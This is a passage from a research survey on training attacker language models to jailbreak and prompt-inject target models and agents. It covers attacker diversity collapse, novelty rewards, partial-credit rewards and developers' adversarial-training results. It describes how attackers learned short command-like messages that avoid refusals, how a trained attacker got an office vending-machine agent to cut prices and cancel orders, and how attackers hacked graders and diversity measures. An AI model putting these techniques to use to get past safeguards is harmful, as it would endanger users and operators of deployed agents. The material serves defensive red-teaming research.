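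| Measure | Target trained too | Frozen target | Target trained too, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| ASR at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| ASR at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The gap between the first two versions was large at iteration 12 but had nearly closed by iteration 24. Tava concludes that training the target delays narrowing by about six iterations but doesn't prevent it.

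The evidence for the delay is weak. Tava's three earlier runs also trained the target, and their retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. These are much closer to the frozen version's 10 than to the 16 of the new run with a trained target, so the new run was unusually slow to narrow. Across all four runs with a trained target, retention at iteration 12 averaged 0.763, still well above the frozen version's 0.496, but only one run had a frozen target. The frozen and trained versions also differed in retention by 0.16 at the second iteration, purely by chance, because their settings were identical for the first two iterations.

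Halving the learning rate slowed both the attacker's progress and its narrowing. When Tava compared the versions at similar success rates, between 40% and 50%, average retention was 0.75 with the half rate, 0.68 with the frozen target, and 0.93 with the trained target at the full rate. Much of the apparent protection at iteration 12 came from the attacker having learned less.

### Six possible causes

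Tava examined six explanations for the narrowing.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to resist most attacks, leaving few that work | The attacker also narrowed against a frozen target | Not required |
| Some kinds of attack work better than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded more often | Present, but the reason is unknown |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeded | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general | Consistent, but not tested directly |
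| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks were as varied as those available | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | The half-rate version had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its diversity | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure exaggerates the loss, for example because attacks get longer | Adjusting for length raised final retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

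To test the second explanation, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. This advantage was about the same with a frozen target and just after a defender update. The defender's updates apparently did not make old successes obsolete, but each update was small, and more thorough training might have had a different effect.

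Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening in each iteration. In the version that trained the target at the full learning rate, it appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks during iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% during the last four iterations. Attacks with different goals also became more alike, so the attacker was reusing much the same pattern regardless of the goal.

Attacks sometimes became more alike even when the attacker did not narrow its mix of broad strategies. In one of the earlier runs, it spread its attempts more evenly over the strategy families that Tava labelled, but the attacks within each family grew more similar. The encoder showed a drop in diversity in that run, although a count of strategies would have shown an increase.

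### From reward to repetition

Tava suggests that the narrowing begins with a small difference in success rates, which the group-relative advantage then turns into repeated updates in the same direction. The calculation below uses the published success rates for a rough check of this idea. It treats all the attacks in an iteration as one group, although the real groups contained 16.

In iterations 7 to 12 of the version just described, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 35% of the time, and other attacks 21%. If one attack in ten used the opening, the overall success rate would be 22.4% and the standard deviation 0.417. The average advantages would be

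with the opening: (0.35 − 0.224) / 0.417 = +0.30

without it: (0.21 − 0.224) / 0.417 = −0.03

By iterations 19 to 24, the success rates were 62% and 52%. If 85% of attacks used the opening, the same calculation would give +0.03 for attacks with it and −0.17 for attacks without it.

Training therefore mainly promotes the common opening at first, and later mainly discourages attacks without it. Attacks with the opening had average advantages between +0.07 and +0.28 in iterations 9 to 14, and attacks without it had average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 in iterations 17 to 21. These attacks still succeeded about half the time. Their advantages were negative because they did slightly worse than a group dominated by the common opening, and the reward gave no credit for being different.

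Some version of this process almost certainly takes place, since the update is designed to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The experiment does not establish how much of the narrowing it causes, because Tava never changed the reward or measured whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. An indirect check gave mixed results. If success drives repetition, a strategy family that is overrepresented among successes should become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between the two was between −0.01 and 0.15 in the three earlier runs, but between 0.30 and 0.65 in the three new ones.

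The reason for the common pattern's higher success rate is also unknown. The pattern may exploit a weakness in the target, the attacker may carry it out better after practice, or it may mislead the judge. Tava judged success with a single classifier and no human checks, so an opening that produced false wins could have spread in the same way as one that produced real successes.

All three versions used a success-only reward. The study gives a plausible explanation of narrowing under that reward, but it can't show whether partial credit would have led to more or less narrowing.

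### Commands instead of persuasion

Slingshot received partial credit for the coherence of its strategy and could send the agent up to three messages. It learned to send short messages that read like instructions to a computer system, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate social manipulation. Independent training runs produced several variants of these short, instruction-like messages.

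A separate attacker, limited to one message of up to 1,024 tokens, also learned to write messages of about 70 tokens. This is better evidence that attackers tend to write short messages than the result from the three-message version, which could write only 64 tokens at a time during training. However, the messages were short partly because the reward's penalty for gibberish also discouraged long, repetitive text. Without that penalty, the attacker often used all 1,024 tokens, mostly to repeat its demand and without adding a new idea.

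Nellessen and Kachman did not report a diversity score, so they based their finding of convergence on reading the attacks. Tests on other models show how an attacker with a narrow range of attacks can do worse than an untrained one. The table compares Slingshot with the same model before training, when it had only instructions to attack.

| Target | ASR@10 before training | ASR@10 after training | Attempts refused before training | Attempts refused after training |
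|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, used in training | 15.0% | 80.4% | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.3% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 15.4% | 3.1% | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 99.5% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused almost every attack from the trained model. The untrained model was a weak attacker, but it occasionally succeeded against these two, perhaps because its attacks were more varied. The trained model did better than the untrained one against most other targets, so the pattern it learned was not specific to a single target.

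Precise commands might work because they get past a refusal, or because they help a confused agent do what it was already willing to do. To limit the second effect, Nellessen and Kachman trained only on tasks where more than half the failures included an explicit refusal. After 100 attempts at each of 575 candidate tasks, they kept 70 for training and 41 for testing.

This filter only reduces the problem, since nearly half the failures on a training task could still have another cause. The drop in refusals on the test tasks, from 66.8% to 10.0%, is stronger evidence that the attacker learned to avoid triggering safeguards. After training, 33% of attempts on those tasks failed but only 10% of all attempts included a refusal, so at least 23% failed without one. Applying the filter again after training would show which tasks still tested the agent's willingness to refuse.

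### Rewards for novelty

Rewarding an attacker for doing something new is the most direct way to discourage repetition. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises an attacker for writing attacks similar to earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues compared their own method with a version that penalised similarity to attacks from the last ten training batches.

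Their own method has the attacker make several attempts at the same goal, five during training and ten during testing. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to an earlier one. From the second attempt onwards, the reward includes a novelty score based on

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

One version compares the full attacks, and another compares only their style.

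The table gives the jailbreak results, averaged over three training runs for each trained method. "General success" means a moderation classifier flagged the reply as unsafe, and "goal success" means the reply met the specific goal. Higher diversity scores mean the attacks differed more from one another.

| Method | General success | Goal success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
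| No reinforcement learning | 1% | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Moderation score as the main reward | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific reward and similarity to an example | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Same, with several attempts and novelty | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with several attempts and style novelty | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker trained mainly on the moderation score almost always succeeded, but its attacks were nearly identical. Adding novelty to the goal-specific method made attacks more varied and reduced general success by only 3 to 10 points, but goal success fell from 15% to 3%. The attacks may have become more varied partly because they strayed from their assigned goals.

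The benefit of novelty rewards was less clear for prompt injections. Average style diversity was 0.56 without a novelty reward, 0.50 with a reward for overall novelty and 0.62 with a reward for style novelty. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Attacks became more varied over successive attempts at the same goal only when the attacker had trained with a novelty reward.

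An attacker can also hack a diversity measure. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to an attack was an easy way to make it look different, so they penalised length. The curiosity reward also raised the diversity scores, but the resulting attacks still looked fairly uniform to human readers.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to diversify attacks by varying the attacker's instructions. For each goal, a larger language model wrote specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise a request, and they combined these into 36,220 training prompts. Successful attacks from the untrained model were still slightly more diverse on average than those from the best trained attackers, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more diverse.

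They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set the untrained model had written. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, the attacker did slightly worse on its training goals but better on new ones, and its successful attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. But the attacker's success rate collapsed with the settings that had worked best without the novelty reward, which used Gemma 3 12B as target and judge and trained for longer.

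Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse and did not have the compute to investigate it. They gave success and novelty equal weight, so a different balance might have worked. The appendix on these runs lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, whereas the main text lists 1.0. If 0.2 is correct, the attacker could have gained more from novelty than from success. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the appendix lists the same value for the run that went well.

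An attacker could also keep earning the novelty reward by writing the same unusual attack every time, since the reward compares new attacks only with a fixed set and never with each other. The better diversity score in the first setting suggests that this did not happen there. But when the researchers read attacks from the runs with the novelty reward, they could not identify anything that made those attacks more creative.

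### Partial credit and diversity

These studies show that a graded reward does not prevent repetition. In the study by Beutel and colleagues, a continuous moderation score led to almost identical attacks. Perez and colleagues also used a graded reward and got repetitive attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which used a graded reward as well, reported the loss of diversity that Tava set out to reproduce. None of these studies trained the same attacker with and without partial credit and compared the diversity of its attacks.

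Partial credit could still slow the narrowing by giving the attacker more than one approach to build on. When one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, a success-only reward gives only that attack a positive advantage. Such groups supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage during the first three updates of Tava's earlier runs. If five near misses in the group earned 0.5 each, the successful attack would have an advantage of +2.57 and each near miss +0.92, so the success would account for about 36% of the group's positive advantage.

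Whether this makes the attacker more varied depends on how much the five near misses differ. If they use different ideas, the update makes all of those ideas more likely to be used again. If they scored well because they share a style the judge favors, the attacker starts to repeat that style before anyone knows whether it works.

Partial credit can also cause narrowing in groups where every attack succeeds or every attack fails. A success-only reward would have no effect in these groups, but partial credit may keep pushing the attacker towards the judge's preferences. Slingshot's coherence score could have caused such narrowing. The attacker trained with the score had a higher ASR@10 than the one trained without it, but Nellessen and Kachman did not measure how diverse either attacker's attacks were, and an attacker can succeed at more tasks while using the same approach on all of them.

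Researchers could test this directly by training Tava's attacker several times with each kind of reward, from the same starting point. They should compare the attackers at equal success rates, because an attacker that has learned little will often look more diverse. People would also need to check a random sample of the successes, so that variety among false successes does not count. A third kind of reward could give partial credit for something a program can verify, such as passing an input filter. If the attacker trained with it stayed more varied than one given partial credit by a language model judge, the judge's preferences would be a likely cause of the narrowing.

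## Developers' reports from adversarial training

Companies that develop language models also train attackers to find weaknesses in their own products and supply examples for adversarial training, in which the target learns to resist attacks. OpenAI has described two of its attackers in some detail. It calls the training of one, GPT-Red, the largest safety training run ever documented. It has not published an experiment that changed only the attacker's reward.

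### Testing drafts before the final attack

OpenAI described the earlier attacker in December 2025. It tries to make the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas do things such as send emails and make bank transactions, which can take the agent tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker can first test draft attacks in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

The record can help the attacker improve its next draft in the same episode, whereas partial credit changes the attacker's weights, which affects later episodes. Suppose the agent considers obeying a planted email but decides against it. The record shows how close the attack came, and the attacker can use that to revise the email. But if the final attack also fails, a success-only reward gives the attacker zero, the same as if the agent had ignored every draft. OpenAI did not publish the reward formula,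 so the Atlas attacker may also have received partial credit.

Testing drafts can still make successes more common. Suppose each draft independently has a 1% chance of working, and the attacker tests up to 20 drafts and submits the first one that works. The chance that an episode succeeds rises from 1% to 18%, and the chance that a group of twelve episodes is informative rises from 11% to 91%. But the attacker now needs about 250 runs of the target for each informative group, compared with 106 without drafts. The extra runs are worthwhile mainly if the attacker learns from the records to improve its later drafts.

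Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised its drafts in sequence than when it made independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

GPT-Red's test records can also include the probabilities of the words in the defender's reply and scores from judge models. Other designers use signals like these as rewards, and the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned to raise one such probability without breaking the defence. An attacker that sees these numbers but isn't rewarded for them gains nothing by raising them unless its final attack works, though misleading numbers may still lead it to waste drafts on attacks that don't work.

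### How GPT-Red earns its reward

When OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, Wallace and colleagues wrote that it earned its reward by causing a "valid failure". According to their paper, a valid attack may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and some tasks also restrict its format or length. Programs and language models check attacks against these rules, and an attack that breaks them earns 0.

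For prompt injections, the attacker earns a reward only when a valid attack achieves its goal. Invalid attacks and valid attacks that the defender resists both earn 0, so until some attacks succeed, the reward does not train the attacker to produce valid ones.

For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward is the rubric score described earlier, so an incomplete answer can earn partial credit. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to prevent reward hacking. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or superficially rework it. The reply to such an attack might otherwise score as very harmful even though it gave the attacker nothing new. The other filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

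These filters do not remove the near-miss problem, but it may matter less for jailbreaks, where a moderately harmful answer can be a real failure. However, the detailed results for GPT-Red provide little evidence about the partial credit OpenAI used, because they all concern prompt injections and GPT-Red received less training on jailbreaks.

OpenAI's researchers had tried to limit reward hacking in an earlier project, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026). They trained a target to obey higher-priority instructions when lower-priority ones conflicted with them. They used only tasks that a program could grade, and excluded jailbreaks because grading them would require a language model judge. They also kept the tasks simple, because an attacker could otherwise win by making a task too difficult, even if the target never obeyed the wrong instruction. For example, an attacker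 could turn a short counting exercise into one with thousands of words.

Programmatic grading still allowed some false wins. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases. In one example, a target's instructions banned emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the reply as a violation, although a person might not have. The researchers judged their validity checks highly effective after a qualitative review, but did not publish error rates for the checks or the graders.

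### A defender that keeps learning

Training the defender changes which attacks earn the most reward. Suppose one kind of attack works 60% of the time and another works 20% of the time. A success-only reward favours the first kind. If the defender then learns to resist the first kind, and that kind's success rate falls to 5%, the same reward favours the second, although neither attack has changed.

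Some kinds of partial credit would respond more slowly to changes in the defender, or not at all. A rubric score for the defender's reply should fall as the defender learns to refuse. But a score for the quality of the attacker's text, like the coherence score that Nellessen and Kachman used, might stay high after the attack had stopped working, so the attacker could keep earning credit for an obsolete strategy.

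Training the defender alongside the attacker can also keep groups informative. If the two improve at similar rates, some attacks will succeed and others will fail. If the defender gets too far ahead, every attempt fails and the cold-start problem returns. In one of OpenAI's runs, the attacker's success rate against a particular defender repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

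The defender's reward also depends on completing the user's task, so the defender cannot earn a perfect score by refusing to do anything. For agent tasks, OpenAI checks the attacker's goal and the user's task separately. If an injection only confuses the agent so that it completes neither, both the attacker and the defender fail.

In controlled experiments with a smaller defender, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers trained by self-play with frozen ones and found that self-play produced the most robust defender, even when the frozen attacker could test drafts of its attacks. But an attacker can be useful without a reward. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues kept their attacker frozen and let it revise its attacks against the improving target, and the target's robustness to human red teamers still rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

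Self-play against a single defender often led the attacker to repeat a narrow class of attacks, as Tava's attackers did. Wallace and colleagues found that training against several defenders with different strengths helped. When an attacker trained against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others. The defenders were frozen, so this result reflects their variety, not their learning.

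### What the attack results show

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 contest in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts.

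GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools in a test on ten data-theft tasks, so comparing them shows more clearly what training added. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also succeeded against a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

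These results show that a success-only reward for injections can train a strong attacker, but they don't show that it can overcome a cold start, because GPT-5.5 could already succeed fairly often. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success, about 81% of groups of twelve would be informative. The actual share would have been lower against the more robust defenders used in training, and OpenAI has not published success rates from the start of the final run. OpenAI's experiments varied the attacker's access to drafts, whether the attacker was trained, and which defenders it faced, but not the reward design.

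### Robustness to other attackers

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave much higher failure rates. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) includes OpenAI's figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes that benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan.

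| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, against Sol | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the copied contest | Below 4% | OpenAI |
| Human attacks from the contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error | OpenAI |
| Strong attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | 11% to just under 50% | OpenAI |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | OpenAI, in MIT Technology Review |
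| Gray Swan benchmark, against Sol | 3.1% for one attempt, 20.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic, in Schneier on Security |

The 0.05% figure is low partly because GPT-5.6 had been trained against attacks from the same source, GPT-Red. GPT-Red had also finished its own training before it supplied those attacks, so it could test drafts against GPT-5.6, but its weights did not adapt to that model's weaknesses. An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 might find other weaknesses, and academic attackers later found some in Luna and Terra.

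MIT Technology Review notes that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that require a conversation and at attacks that use images. A target could resist almost everything GPT-Red writes and still be vulnerable to a person who is good at either kind of attack. Grading errors could also distort such low rates. A grader that wrongly recorded one failure in every 2,000 replies would produce a measured rate of 0.05% even if the target never failed, and a grader that missed real failures would make the measured rate too low.

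The Gray Swan results suggest that the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 did not hold against every attacker. Within 15 attempts, GPT-5.5 failed in 20.8% of cases and Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic published this comparison and its own model came first, so an independent repeat would be useful. The benchmark measures indirect injections, whereas the 0.05% figure is for direct ones.

Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO* that its reported attack success rates were below 10% for fixed attacks but above 95% for the strongest adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target. They attribute this partly to Meta-SecAlign's training on weak attacks. They trained their own target on stronger attacks, which they found with a search method that made up to 240 attempts, and also changed the training objective.

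They then tested it with three other adaptive attacks. The strongest had a 13.3% success rate, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Robustness can therefore extend beyond the attacks used in training, but a developer has to test the target with different attackers to know whether it does.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Google

Other developers' attack success rates are harder to connect with reward design. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results from reinforcement-learning campaigns of 200 attempts. The number of attempts measures the attacker's persistence, but it doesn't show whether near misses received partial reward.

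An adaptive attacker may not need a reward. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an internal adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as combining known techniques. The attacker's 1% success rate measures how well the extension resisted those techniques, and Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved. For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found that Google's model card reports improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates by product type.

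Anthropic's 2026 results also show how much a comparison between targets can depend on the test. The table combines the Gray Swan results with those from another prompt-injection test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The second test evaluated the models with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards.

| Target | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Other test, attack success rate |
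|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the four models on the Gray Swan benchmark and the most robust on the other test. Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5 on the first test, but about 32 times as often on the second. The reversal could reflect the different attackers, as well as any differences in the scenarios or in how each test counts attempts.
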